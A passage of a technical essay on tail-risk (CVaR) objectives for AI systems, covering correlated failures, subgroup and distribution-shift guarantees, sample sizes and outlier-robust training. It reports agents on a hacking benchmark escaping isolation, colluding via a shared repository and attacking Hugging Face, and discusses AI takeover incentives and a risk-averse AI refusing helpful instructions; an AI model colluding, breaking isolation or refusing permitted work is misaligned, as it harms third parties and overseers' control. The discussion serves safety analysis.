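The result for 100 million cases depends on errors being independent across cases. Suppose instead that A has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that causes catastrophic errors in 1% of cases, and that it makes none without the flaw. The overall rate is still 0.01% and the expected total is still 15 million. But if the flaw is present, 100 million cases produce a million catastrophic errors and a total cost of about 1.005 billion. That is the CVaR of A's total at α = 1%, compared with about 16 million for B, and adding more cases doesn't reduce this risk.

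Neither the average loss nor the CVaR of individual cases reflects the difference, because the distribution of losses on a single case is the same as before. The difference is in how failures occur together across a deployment. A still has the lower expected total loss, so the case for B depends on whether a million catastrophes at once are more than a million times as bad as one. They could be if they overwhelm hospitals or bankrupt everyone who would have paid for the damage.

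An incident in July 2026 shows how failures can become correlated. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to isolate them from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

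Early on July 11, one agent found a way to extract unrelated data from Hugging Face's server. After another agent reproduced it and posted the result, hundreds of agents switched to the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. METR studied only agents that used the board, so this is not a rate for all the agents OpenAI launched.

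Such contact can make a large attack much more likely without changing the average number of attackers. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would join, and more than 40 would be extraordinarily unlikely. If there were instead a 1% chance that a shared discovery drew in all of them, the average would still be 12, but there would be a 1% chance of an attack by all 1,200.

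Scoring each run separately would also miss part of the harm. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. Such a run might look like an ordinary failure, even though it helped other agents cheat.

### What risk attitude an AI system should have

The costs a developer uses in training are different from the preferences a trained AI system ends up with. Forethought argues for making AI systems risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. For example, such a system would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

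The purpose is to make cooperation attractive to an AI whose goals its developers did not intend. Suppose such an AI has a 50% chance of seizing control of the universe and nothing if it fails. If its utility rises in proportion to resources, a certain payment would have to be worth more than half the universe to dissuade it. Forethought proposes the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w)

where w is wealth in dollars. This function never exceeds 1, so even unlimited wealth adds little to the utility of a few hundred dollars. If the AI believes it has a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment, about $394 is enough to make it cooperate.

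This is constant absolute risk aversion, which satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Forethought prefers it to rank-dependent theories such as Buchak's partly because agents that satisfy the axioms can't be exploited by the usual "money pumps", series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off.

Too much risk aversion creates other problems. An AI with a much more sharply curved utility function might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. If it also cared only about human welfare, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people but slightly raise the risk of a terrible future. Forethought considers the possibility that such an AI would try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse, and advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximization.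 It is also uncertain whether training on small gambles would affect an AI's behavior when it had a real chance to take control. Forethought reports substantial but imperfect generalization to very high stakes in early experiments with language models.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes two approaches for AI agents that act on someone's behalf. A "proxy agent" copies its user's attitude to risk, while designers set or restrict the risk attitude of an "off-the-shelf tool" to produce good outcomes. Most people are at least moderately risk-averse, so a proxy agent would often give up some expected gain to protect its user from a large loss. This makes sense for one person's savings, because other users' gains do not compensate that person. A designer responsible for millions of users also has to consider whether their agents could all make the same mistake at once, a risk that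 no individual user's preference reflects.

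## What a low tail risk guarantees

A developer with no settled view on risk aversion may still want a low CVaR, because it limits the average loss of any large enough subgroup, the average loss after the mix of cases changes, and the probability of a severe loss. These limits hold with certainty if the developer knows the CVaR of the whole population. Estimating it from a sample adds error, but conformal methods can turn such estimates into guarantees.

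### Subgroups that nobody has named

Suppose a subgroup makes up a fraction g of all cases, and g is at least α. Then

average loss of the subgroup ≤ CVaR_α

The proof uses the reweighting view, in which the adversary may multiply any case's weight by up to 1/α. The adversary could keep only the subgroup by multiplying its members' weights by 1/g and all other weights by zero. This is allowed because 1/g is at most 1/α. CVaR is the highest average the adversary can reach, so it can't be lower than the subgroup's average.

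The proof works for any subgroup, so nobody has to know who belongs to it. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) states the result for groups that may overlap, and training requires only the size of the smallest group. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) shows how to choose α this way for a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. To protect patients aged 50 or over of every race, it sets α to 5%, the share of patients in the smallest of these groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) instead treats α as a setting to tune, and a tuned α may be larger than the share of the group that needs protection.

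The average loss also gives a subgroup some protection, but much less. For losses of zero or more, *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) states the relation

average loss ≤ CVaR_α ≤ average loss / α

If we know only each system's average loss, a subgroup containing 1% of cases could have an average loss of up to 15 under System A and 16 under System B. If we also know the CVaRs at α = 1%, these limits fall to 10.99 for System A and 1 for System B.

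This weakness affects any rule based on averages. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. Its rule accepts a change that helps enough on tasks the agent used to fail, as long as the average size of the change's effect on the other tasks stays below a limit. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so with a limit of 0.01, the rule could accept a change that turned certain success into certain failure on 1% of the tasks the agent already handled.

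A group smaller than α has weaker protection from CVaR. If losses are never negative, adding other cases to the group until it reaches size α can't reduce its total loss, and the enlarged group's average is at most CVaR. So

average loss of a group of size g < α ≤ (α/g) × CVaR_α

At α = 1%, a group containing 0.1% of cases could have an average loss of ten times the CVaR.

A developer who is unsure which α to use can instead set the highest acceptable average loss and find the smallest α at which CVaR stays within it. Li and colleagues call this α a certificate of robustness. If the limit is 2, System A's certificate is 7.5%, so every subgroup at least that large has an average loss of 2 or less. System B's loss never exceeds 1, so subgroups of any size meet the limit.

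### New mixtures of the same cases

CVaR_α also bounds the average loss if the population changes. If no case becomes more than 1/α times as probable as before, the new distribution is one of the reweightings the adversary is allowed, so its average loss is at most CVaR_α.

At α = 1%, the guarantee covers shifts that make any case up to 100 times as common. Suppose a change of users makes the inputs that cause A's catastrophes 50 times as common. A's average loss rises from 0.15 to about 5.05, which is below its CVaR of 10.99. If those inputs become 200 times as common, the average loss is about 20, and the guarantee no longer applies.

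In federated learning on phones, Laguel and colleagues treat a new user's data as a mixture of the data on the training phones. They define the user's conformity as the smallest ratio of any phone's training weight to its weight in that mixture. If the conformity is at least 20%, no phone has more than five times its training weight in the mixture, so the user's average loss is at most the CVaR over phones at α = 20%.

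### The chance of a severe loss

The limit for small groups also gives a limit on rare disasters. Let p be the probability of a loss of t or more, where t is above VaR, so that p is at most α. These cases form a group of size p whose average loss is at least t. Therefore t ≤ (α/p) × CVaR_α, which rearranges to

P(L ≥ t) ≤ α × CVaR_α / t

For System B at α = 1%, the probability of a loss of 1,000 is at most 0.01 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Markov's inequality, which uses only the average, gives a looser bound of 0.16/1,000, or 16 in 100,000.

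The formula fails for losses at or below VaR. With t = 0.5, for example, it would limit B's error rate to 2%, but the true rate is 16%.

Nobody can improve the formula without more information. The system whose only errors are one catastrophe in 100,000 cases has the same CVaR as B and reaches the limit exactly. But a developer who knows CVaR usually knows VaR as well, and can apply Markov's inequality to the excess over VaR:

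P(L ≥ t) ≤ α × (CVaR_α − VaR_α) / (t − VaR_α)

| Limit on the probability of a loss of 1,000 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| From the average | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 |
| From CVaR at α = 1% | 1.1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| From CVaR and VaR at α = 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| True probability | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |

Engineers use a related quantity, the buffered probability of failure, which is the size of the tail whose average loss equals the failure threshold. For A and a threshold of 500, it is about 2 in 10,000, twice the probability of exceeding 500. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) splits it into the probability of failure and the probability of near-failure. Requiring a buffered probability of at most α is equivalent to requiring a CVaR_α of at most the threshold, but minimizing the buffered probability can produce a different design from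 minimizing CVaR_α.

### Cases the population does not contain

Reweighting can't add inputs that are missing from the population, because multiplying a probability of zero by 1/α still gives zero. A low CVaR measured only on dry roads therefore guarantees nothing about errors on snow.

An attacker can break the condition even with familiar inputs, by finding one that makes System A fail catastrophically and submitting it every time. A's average loss is then 1,000. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) offers a guarantee that assumes a limit on how far inputs move, rather than on how much more common they become. It suits slightly altered inputs but doesn't cover an attacker who can send entirely different ones.

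A low tail loss may still be a useful sign where the guarantee doesn't apply. Li and colleagues compared four satellite image classifiers that were all about 60% accurate on images taken up to 2013. On those images, DenseNet IRM had the lowest average cross-entropy, while CLIP WiSE-FT, which builds on a model pretrained on 400 million image–text pairs, had the lowest loss on the worst subgroups. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was 56% accurate and the others were 51% to 53% accurate. This is only one comparison, and the pretraining may explain both CLIP WiSE-FT's low tail loss and its higher accuracy on the later images.

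Some cases in the population have hidden outcomes. For example, a bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives the full range of CVaRs consistent with the observed data, given an assumption about how far the hidden outcomes may differ from a prediction. The model has a guarantee only if the top of that range is acceptable. More data on approved loans does not remove the uncertainty about refused applicants.

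### Surrogate loss and harm

The guarantees apply to the loss used to compute the CVaR. In training, this loss is usually a surrogate such as cross-entropy. A limit on the surrogate also limits harm only if harm never exceeds some known multiple of the surrogate.

With two classes, a wrong answer means the model gave the true class a probability of 50% or less, so its cross-entropy is at least 0.693. If the worst error does 1,000 units of harm, then harm is at most 1,000/0.693, or about 1,443, times the cross-entropy. So even with a cross-entropy CVaR of 0.1, which looks excellent, a subgroup's average harm could be as high as 144 units.

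A surrogate loss and the error rate can rank models differently, as they did for classifiers C and D. On the earlier satellite images, DenseNet IRM had a lower average cross-entropy than CLIP WiSE-FT (2.44 against 2.78) but also a lower accuracy (59% against 61%). Zhai and colleagues saw a similar mismatch during training on the COMPAS data. The tail loss fell steadily on both training and test data, but the accuracy on the worst group kept fluctuating, which they attribute to outliers.

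### Why the limit is often loose

CVaR averages the loss over the worst fraction α of cases, which may have nothing in common except bad luck. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives an example with one input x, which lies between −1 and 0 for a minority of 15% and between 0 and 1 for the majority. The target is |x|, with standard normal noise added for the majority only. The model predicts θx, and its loss is the absolute error.

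Ordinary training gives θ = 1, which is right for the majority apart from the noise. The average loss is 1 for the minority and 0.80 for the majority. The CVaR at α = 15% is about 1.89, nearly twice the minority's average. It is this high because about three quarters of the worst cases are majority cases with large noise, so training on that tail would mostly fit noise.

Duchi and colleagues therefore average out the noise first by taking the expected loss at each value of x. They then compute the CVaR of these expected losses, which is about 1.16 here. This is still an upper bound on the average loss of every group of at least 15% that x defines, and it is much closer to the minority's actual loss. Li and colleagues use the same approach with whatever features the developer selects. When they used all the recorded features of the warfarin patients, the models they tested had a loss on the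 worst 5% of up to six times their average loss.

The tighter, feature-based limit covers fewer groups. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime. If income also matters but isn't in the data, two racial groups with the same recorded features may have different average losses, and the limit can miss the difference. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) finds the same gap for the effects of a treatment or policy. The worst-off group of a given size does at least as badly as the worst-off group of that size that recorded features can define, so we can use the feature-based figure to detect a harmed group but not to rule one out.

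When the loss only counts errors, CVaR depends only on the error rate, so the case-level limit gives no information beyond the average. With other losses, minimizing the limit can select a good model even if the limit is loose. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) analyzes two simple problems with mixed populations, estimating a mean and fitting a line. In these problems, as α shrinks toward zero, the model with the lowest CVaR approaches the one with the lowest loss on the worst subpopulation.

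### Calibration inside and outside the tail

The guarantees concern losses, but many users need accurate probabilities. If a model is calibrated, 5% of the patients it gives a 5% chance of disease turn out to have it.

Suppose 5% of a large group of patients have a disease, and all the patients have the same recorded features. Minimizing the average cross-entropy gives everyone a forecast of 5%. At α = 20%, the tail contains all the sick patients and enough healthy ones to fill the remaining 15%, so a quarter of the tail is sick. The forecast with the lowest CVaR is therefore 25%, which matches the disease rate in the tail but is five times the rate in the whole group. Raising the forecast from 5% to 25% lowers the CVaR from 0.79 to 0.56 but raises the average loss from 0.20 to 0.34.

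Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, reach a similar, more general conclusion, that CVaR improves calibration in the tail at the expense of other cases. They split CVaR into calibration errors and refinement errors, the latter measuring how well the predictions separate different outcomes. CVaR neither rewards nor penalizes calibration errors outside the tail. These errors appear in the formula with a minus sign, but the average error over all cases includes them with a plus sign, so they cancel. Calibration there suffers because one model has to handle both kinds of case, as with the identical patients.

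Verma and colleagues also claim that average calibration and refinement can only improve. But their sum can't improve, because it is the average loss, which ERM already minimizes.

In the paper's simulation of 5,000 patients, 20% of them with a rare disease, training logistic regression on CVaR instead of the average loss did improve calibration overall. The calibration error fell from 6.44% to 3.67% over all patients and from 21.08% to 7.53% among the sick. However, the simulated data did not fit the logistic form, so the model trained on the average loss was poorly calibrated. The tail was also the worst 70% of cases by the paper's definition of CVaR, which is a very mild setting. The figure for the sick is hard to interpret, because a model can be perfectly calibrated over the whole population without being calibrated on a group selected by outcome.

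## How much data a tail objective needs

A low CVaR over the whole population limits subgroup losses and severe errors, but developers train and test on samples. At α = 1%, the tail of a 10,000-case sample has only 100 cases, which may not include the errors that matter most. An error that occurs once in 100,000 cases is missing from about 90% of samples of this size. A developer needs about 300,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

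The system whose only error is a catastrophe costing 1,000 in one case out of 100,000 has a true CVaR of 1 at α = 1%. Most samples of 10,000 cases contain no catastrophe and give a measured CVaR of 0. About 9% of samples contain exactly one, which gives a measured CVaR of 10. The measured values average 1 over many samples, but no single sample of this size gives 1.

### Where the factor of α comes from

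The threshold formula writes CVaR as VaR plus 1/α times the average excess over VaR. If a tester already knows VaR, the only error is in the average excess, so

standard error of CVaR = (standard deviation of the excess) / (α√n)

How large this can be depends on what we assume about the losses. If they all lie between 0 and B, the excess is at most B, and it is zero in all but a fraction α of cases. Its mean square is then at most αB², and its standard deviation at most B√α. The standard error is therefore at most

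B√α / (α√n) = B/√(αn)

This is the standard error of an ordinary average over αn cases with a standard deviation of B.

Suppose instead that we know only that the mean square of the loss is at most v. Rarer losses can then be larger, so the standard deviation of the excess can be close to √v however small α is. The upper limit on the standard error becomes √v/(α√n). To keep the same absolute error when α falls from 100% to 1%, a developer may need about 100 times as much data if the losses are bounded, and 10,000 times as much if only their mean square is bounded.

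The factor 1/α also appears when the variance is infinite. For a Pareto loss with a tail index of 1.5, a few enormous losses cause most of the error in a sample average. These losses are all in the tail, so at α = 1% the CVaR estimate has the same error multiplied by 100. But CVaR is about 22 times the average, so its relative error is only about 4.6 times as large. Matching the average's relative error takes 100 times the data, because only αn of the n sampled losses are above VaR, and these follow a Pareto distribution with the same index.

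Two systems can be easier to rank by CVaR than by average loss, even when the CVaR estimate has a larger standard error. For System A, the standard error of CVaR at α = 1% is 999/√n, about 100 times that of its average loss. But the gap between A and B is 9.99 in CVaR and only 0.01 in average loss, so the CVaR gap reaches two standard errors at 40,000 cases, while the gap in average loss needs four million. With 40,000 cases, B ranks ahead on CVaR whenever A's sample contains a catastrophe, which happens 98% of the time. A ranks ahead on average loss, as it should, in only about 63% of samples.

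### What the guarantees assume

These calculations apply to one finished system. A guarantee for training must also account for the possibility that training selected a model that happened to do well on the sample.

Soma and Yoshida assume that losses lie between 0 and 1 and are convex in the parameters, with a slope of at most G. Their algorithm passes through the data once, updating the model and the threshold after each case. If D is the largest distance between two permitted settings of the parameters, the expected CVaR exceeds the best possible by at most

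√(G² + (1 − α)²)/α × √(D² + 1)/√n

With G = D = 1 and α = 1%, the bound is 1.99 for 10,000 cases, which guarantees nothing because no loss exceeds 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about four million cases, compared with 200 for the ordinary average. For smooth losses, the bound for repeated passes through the same data is at most about 2.9 times as large. Without convexity, there is still a bound on the gap between training and population performance, but it shrinks more slowly with n.

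Lee, Park and Shin, in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, drop the convexity assumption and require only bounded losses. Their bound depends on the Rademacher average, which measures how easily the models can fit noise by how well their losses can match random plus and minus signs. The bound applies to the model with the lowest CVaR on the sample, which training a neural network may not find. For CVaR, they multiply the corresponding bound for the average loss by 1/α. With losses between 0 and 1 and α = 1%, their bound requires about 15 million cases to measure a single system's CVaR to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, whereas the variance calculation suggests about 40,000.

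The difference arises because both proofs use the maximum slope of the excess term, 1/α, and don't use the fact that the excess is zero in 99% of cases. The best sampling method that Levy and colleagues analyzed needs only 1/α times as much computation as ERM, which corresponds to the milder 1/√(αn) scaling.

Holland and Haress allow losses to be unbounded if their variance is finite. They estimate VaR from one half of the data, then apply a robust method such as median-of-means to the other half to estimate the average tail loss. The distribution function must be neither flat nor very steep near VaR, which again rules out Systems A and B. At α = 1% and 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 2,150 cases in each half. Its error bound has one part for the variance of the tail losses and another for the error in VaR. For bounded losses, the variance part scales like 1/√(αn), but the VaR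 part still scales like 1/(α√n).

Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019) studied heavy-tailed losses whose variance may be infinite. According to Mulumudi and colleagues, the 2019 result assumes a strictly increasing distribution function, and their own proof gives the same rate without that assumption.

### The cost of not knowing the threshold

An error in VaR affects the threshold formula much less than Holland and Haress's method. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that at α = 1% the VaR is 0.99 and the CVaR is 0.995. A sample of 10,000 typically locates VaR to within about 0.001, so a tester might use 0.989 as the threshold. Holland and Haress add up the losses above the estimated threshold and divide by α. On average this gives 1.094, because 1.1% of cases lie above the threshold but the method divides by 1%. The threshold formula gives 0.99505, because it is flat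 at its minimum and a small error in the threshold hardly changes its value.

Mulumudi and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that moving the threshold by a small amount u away from VaR changes the fraction of cases above it by about u^κ. Ignoring logarithms, the error in the threshold shrinks like n^(−1/(2κ)), and its effect on CVaR shrinks like

(1/α) × n^(−(κ+1)/(2κ))

When losses have a positive density near VaR, κ = 1, so the threshold error shrinks like 1/√n and its effect like 1/n. For every κ, the effect shrinks faster than 1/√n, while the main error, from averaging the tail, shrinks at best like 1/√n in their bounds. By these rates, the effect of the threshold error becomes smaller than the main error as data accumulate, although they call the threshold error "essential in heavy-tailed regimes".

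System A has almost no threshold error. About 5% of its losses are exactly 1 and very few are higher, so the measured VaR at α = 1% is 1 in nearly every sample of 10,000.

When hardly any losses lie near the threshold (VaR), a tiny change in the distribution can also move it a long way, as Mulumudi and colleagues show. They conclude that CVaR decisions are stable only when the threshold is stable. That seems too strong, because in the earlier example of ten losses, every threshold from 2 to 5 gives the same CVaR and leaves the same two cases in the tail. A jump across such an empty gap changes neither the CVaR nor the training gradient.

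### Bounds when the variance is infinite

The main results of Mulumudi and colleagues require only that the mean of L^(1+λ) is at most M, for some λ between 0 and 1. Let d be the pseudo-dimension of the set of models, a measure of how many different patterns of loss it can produce. With probability 1 − δ, they claim, the model with the lowest CVaR on the sample exceeds the best possible CVaR by at most a constant times

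(1/α) × M^(1/(1+λ)) × [(d log n + log(1/δ))/n]^(λ/(1+λ))

A sample provides less information if successive cases resemble each other, as they may in a log from one deployed system. When this dependence fades exponentially with the distance between cases, the bound replaces the sample size n with n/log n, so 10,000 cases count as roughly 1,100.

The lower bound relies on losses so rare that a sample of n cases may not contain them. Under the moment limit, a loss that occurs in one case out of n can be as large as (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)), which is 464 for n = 10,000, M = 1 and λ = 0.5. Such a loss adds 0.046 to the average and 4.6 to the CVaR at α = 1%, but 37% of samples of 10,000 cases don't contain it.

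To prove this, Mulumudi and colleagues construct a list of rare types of case and a set of models, each of which avoids losses on a different half of the list. They then define one population for each model, in which the types its model handles well are slightly more common. A sample contains too few rare cases to show which population it came from, so any learning method will often choose the wrong model.

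In this construction, less than a fraction α of cases have any loss, so every model's CVaR is its average loss divided by α. Multiplying the lower bound on CVaR by α therefore gives a lower bound on average loss, and ERM has the same trouble choosing a model. The resulting error is 1/α times larger when measured in CVaR than in average loss.

### Checking the logarithmic term

In these bounds, higher confidence requires little extra data because δ appears only inside a logarithm. This logarithmic dependence does not hold for a plain average of heavy-tailed losses.

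Take n = 10,000, M = 1 and λ = 0.5 again, and let a system have a loss of 29,240 with probability 2 in 10 million and no loss otherwise. This satisfies the moment limit. At α = 1% the true CVaR is about 0.6. With probability 0.2%, the sample contains the loss and the measured CVaR is at least 292. For a single fixed model, Mulumudi and colleagues bound the overestimate by

(2/α) × M^(1/(1+λ)) × [log(2/δ)/n]^(λ/(1+λ))

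With δ = 0.1%, the bound is about 18, so an error above 18 should occur at most 0.1% of the time. In the example, a much larger error occurs 0.2% of the time, so the bound as stated is false.

The gap is in the appendix, where the argument leads to a bound containing δ^(−1/(1+λ)). This factor grows much faster than a logarithm as δ shrinks, and the bound does not improve with more data when λ is below 1. Mulumudi and colleagues then state the logarithmic version as a known result. Standard moment inequalities do give the n^(−λ/(1+λ)) rate at any fixed confidence level, but with the power of δ in place of the logarithm.

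Part of the claim still holds. Losses can't be negative, so a sample average is unlikely to fall far below the true mean, and underestimates obey a logarithmic bound. A bad model looks good when its loss is underestimated, so the bound for a finite set of models can still depend logarithmically on the number of models. Overestimates matter only for the best model, which a learner may reject because of one unlucky case.

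The logarithm is justified for their truncated estimator. In the example, that estimator would cap the loss of 29,240 at 464, reducing the measured CVaR from 292 to 4.6. However, setting the cap requires knowing M and λ.

### When one case changes the chosen model

Mulumudi and colleagues also claim that a single observation can change which model CVaR selects, "unlike mean-risk ERM". In their example, two models have zero loss in slightly more than a fraction 1 − α of cases. In the remaining cases, model 1 has a heavy-tailed loss z. Model 2 has a loss of z plus a small penalty, except that when z is between n and 2n its loss is lower by a fixed fraction of n.

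Suppose a sample has 10,000 cases, 90 of them with a loss, and α = 1%. Compared with model 1, model 2 adds a penalty of 1 to every loss but reduces losses between 10,000 and 20,000 by 5,000. Model 1 is better in the population because losses in that range are extremely rare. If the sample contains one, model 2's total loss is 4,910 lower, so the learner chooses model 2. If that case is replaced with a harmless one, model 1's total is 89 lower, so the learner chooses model 1.

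The chance of drawing such a sample is at least a constant times n^(1−p)/(log n)², where p, between 1 and 2, is the highest power of the loss with a finite mean. It goes to zero slowly as n grows. At p = 1.5, 100 times as much data makes n^(1−p) only ten times smaller. The example also changes with the sample size, since the reduction always applies to losses between n and 2n, so the result doesn't show that any fixed pair of models stays this unstable.

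It also doesn't distinguish CVaR from ERM. Both models have zero loss in more than 99% of cases, before and after the replacement, so each model's CVaR is exactly 100 times its average loss. ERM therefore chooses the same model as CVaR in both samples, and its choice flips with the same probability.

The choice between systems A and B is similarly fragile with bounded losses. Suppose the minor errors occur at their true rates in a sample of 10,000. If A has two catastrophes, its average is 0.25 and ERM selects B. Removing one lowers the average to 0.15, and ERM selects A. The chance of exactly two catastrophes is 18%. With CVaR, exactly one catastrophe, which has a 37% chance, puts B ahead, and removing it produces a tie.

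One case can move CVaR by up to 1/α times as much as it moves the average. If the gap between the models is the same under both objectives, a smaller loss can therefore change which model is chosen under CVaR. In the two-model example, the gap under CVaR is also 1/α times as large, so the two effects cancel.

### Getting more tail cases

Tail cases rarely turn up by chance, so a developer can search for them deliberately. This improves an estimate only if the developer can work out how common the cases are in ordinary use.

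Importance sampling draws some kinds of case more often than they occur and corrects for this with weights. If a case has probability p in the population and the developer draws it with probability q, its weight is p/q. The estimate of CVaR becomes

the minimum over η of η + (1/α) × (average of weight × max(L − η, 0))

For a fixed threshold, the weighted average excess is unbiased if the weights are correct and every kind of case that can exceed the threshold has some chance of being selected.

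Suppose all of System A's catastrophes occur in a recognizable group that makes up 1% of cases, such as requests involving drug doses. A tester draws half of a 10,000-case sample from this group, then weights each case from the group by 0.02 and every other case by 1.98. The sample contains about 50 catastrophes instead of one, and the standard error of the CVaR at α = 1% falls from 9.99 to about 1.4. Without oversampling the group, the tester would need about 500,000 cases to get a standard error that low.

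The method depends on guessing correctly where the catastrophes are. A catastrophe outside the group would add about 20 to the estimate, twice what it would add in an ordinary sample, and the tester would be less likely to see it. The weights must also be right. If the group really makes up 2% of cases, the tester will underestimate the catastrophes' contribution by half. Without any weights, half of the tail would consist of catastrophes and the measured CVaR would be about 500.

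In a deliberate search, people or programs try to make the system fail. This can find errors too rare to appear in any random sample of practical size, but the tester usually doesn't know how likely the search was to produce each case, and so can't calculate weights. A successful search proves that a failure exists and shows how severe it is, but doesn't measure the failure's frequency or the system's CVaR.

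Adding discovered failures to a dataset without weighting them by how often they occur in ordinary use changes the objective. If a developer adds 100 catastrophes to 10,000 ordinary cases, the catastrophes fill almost the whole 1% tail, and the CVaR is about 990. Training on this set may be a sensible way to fix those failures, but it minimizes tail loss for a population in which catastrophes make up about 1% of cases. To estimate the weights, the developer could count how often inputs of the same kind appear in a large log of ordinary use.

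In bandit learning, collecting data can cause harm. A bandit learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the loss from its pick, so it has to try an option to learn its risk. Suppose each of ten options causes a catastrophe in one trial out of 10,000. Trying one option about 30,000 times gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe, and doing this for all ten would cause about 30 catastrophes. Soma and Yoshida describe online algorithms by Cardoso and Xu (2019) that minimize CVaR with this kind of feedback, but these algorithms still learn about severe losses by incurring them. Holland and Haress point out that the algorithms also assume bounded losses.

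Bandit learning with catastrophes can avoid most of that harm by using different data for the two kinds of loss. The learner estimates minor losses from its real picks, dividing each loss by the probability of making that pick. This keeps the estimate unbiased but noisy for options the learner rarely tries. The learner estimates catastrophic losses from simulated cases that make catastrophes common, then reweights those cases to match their real frequency. The simulated trials harm nobody, but any mismatch with real use can bias the estimate. If an option's catastrophes are half as likely in the simulation as in reality, the learner estimates half the true risk, however many cases it simulates.

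## Outliers and wrong labels in the tail

Some training examples are wrong because annotators misread cases, sensors fail or clerks mix up records. A tail objective can give a few of these faulty examples most of the weight, while an average gives each one the same small weight as any other example. More data doesn't help if the new cases contain the same share of mistakes.

### Why wrong labels collect in the tail

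Suppose 2% of the training labels are wrong and a model gives the right answer on every case. Its loss is high only where the label is wrong, so at α = 5% the tail contains all the mislabeled examples. Each example in the tail counts 20 times as much as it does in the average, which raises the mislabeled examples' share of the total weight from 2% to 40%. At α = 2% or less, the tail contains only mislabeled examples.

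Suppose 2% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, and all the inputs look alike, so the model can't tell which labels are wrong. Minimizing the average cross-entropy gives the right class a probability of 98%, which matches the labels. Minimizing the CVaR at α = 5% lowers the CVaR from 1.58 to 0.67, but it gives the right class only 60%, because 40% of the labels in the tail are wrong. In this example, minimizing the CVaR gives each class 50%, which is useless as a prediction, whenever α is at most twice the rate of wrong labels (4%).

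A flexible network can also reduce its tail loss by memorizing the wrong labels. It may then make mistakes on new cases that resemble the mislabeled ones.

Mulumudi and colleagues calculate how a tiny amount of contamination at a single point shifts the CVaR solution. Only losses above the threshold contribute gradients, so an outlier does little harm unless the model fits it badly, in which case it can do a lot.

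### The COMPAS experiments

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues tested whether outliers explain why tail objectives often do badly on real data. They trained models on 5,049 cases from the COMPAS criminal records to predict whether someone would reoffend within two years. They measured each model's accuracy on all test cases and its lowest accuracy on any of four overlapping groups: white people, people of other races, men and women.

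In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network with ERM, CVaR, and χ²-DRO, which gives examples ever more weight as their loss grows. On the original data, CVaR and χ²-DRO had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated even as the tail losses fell.

Zhai and colleagues then removed likely outliers:

1. Train a model with ERM.
2. Delete the 200 training cases with the highest losses.
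3. Start again with a new model on the remaining cases, and repeat until there have been five rounds.

This deleted 1,000 cases and left 4,049. On the reduced training set, both tail methods became stable and performed well. Finally, Zhai and colleagues flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. ERM's accuracy fell only slightly, but the tail methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

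The deletion test is weaker evidence about wrong labels than it may seem, because it probably deleted many valid cases. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may delete some valid cases and keep some outliers. Reoffending is hard to predict, so even accurate records can fit a model badly. An ordinary model is wrong on about 31% of COMPAS test cases, and the procedure deleted the 20% of training cases that fitted worst. Many of these may be accurate records of people who did the opposite of what their features suggested. The test shows that tail objectives do badly when many outcomes are unpredictable, whether or not the labels are wrong.

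Flipping labels tests the effect of mistakes directly, because the experimenters know the flipped labels are wrong. But 20% is a high error rate, and random flips are easier for ERM to average out than systematic mistakes.

### DORO: discarding the highest losses first

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), ignores the very worst losses and applies the tail objective to the rest. The developer chooses the contamination rate ε, the fraction of examples to ignore. Each training step then works as follows:

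1. Draw a batch of n examples and compute their losses.
2. Sort the losses and set aside the εn highest, rounded down.
3. Find the threshold that minimizes the tail objective on the remaining examples.
4. Take a gradient step to reduce that objective.

For example, the ten losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 20 have a CVaR of 12.5 at α = 20%. With ε = 10%, DORO drops the loss of 20. The worst 20% of the remaining nine is 1.8 cases, so the CVaR falls to (5 + 0.8 × 2) / 1.8 ≈ 3.67.

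Unlike the COMPAS deletions, DORO's exclusions are temporary. An example that DORO ignores in one step can count again later if other examples have higher losses by then. DORO also needs only one training run and works on streaming data.

Its guarantee assumes that a fraction 1 − ε of the training data comes from the clean population and that the rest can come from anywhere. If the mean square of the clean loss is at most σ², then with unlimited data, the model with the lowest DORO value has a CVaR on the clean population that exceeds the best possible by at most

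(2σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

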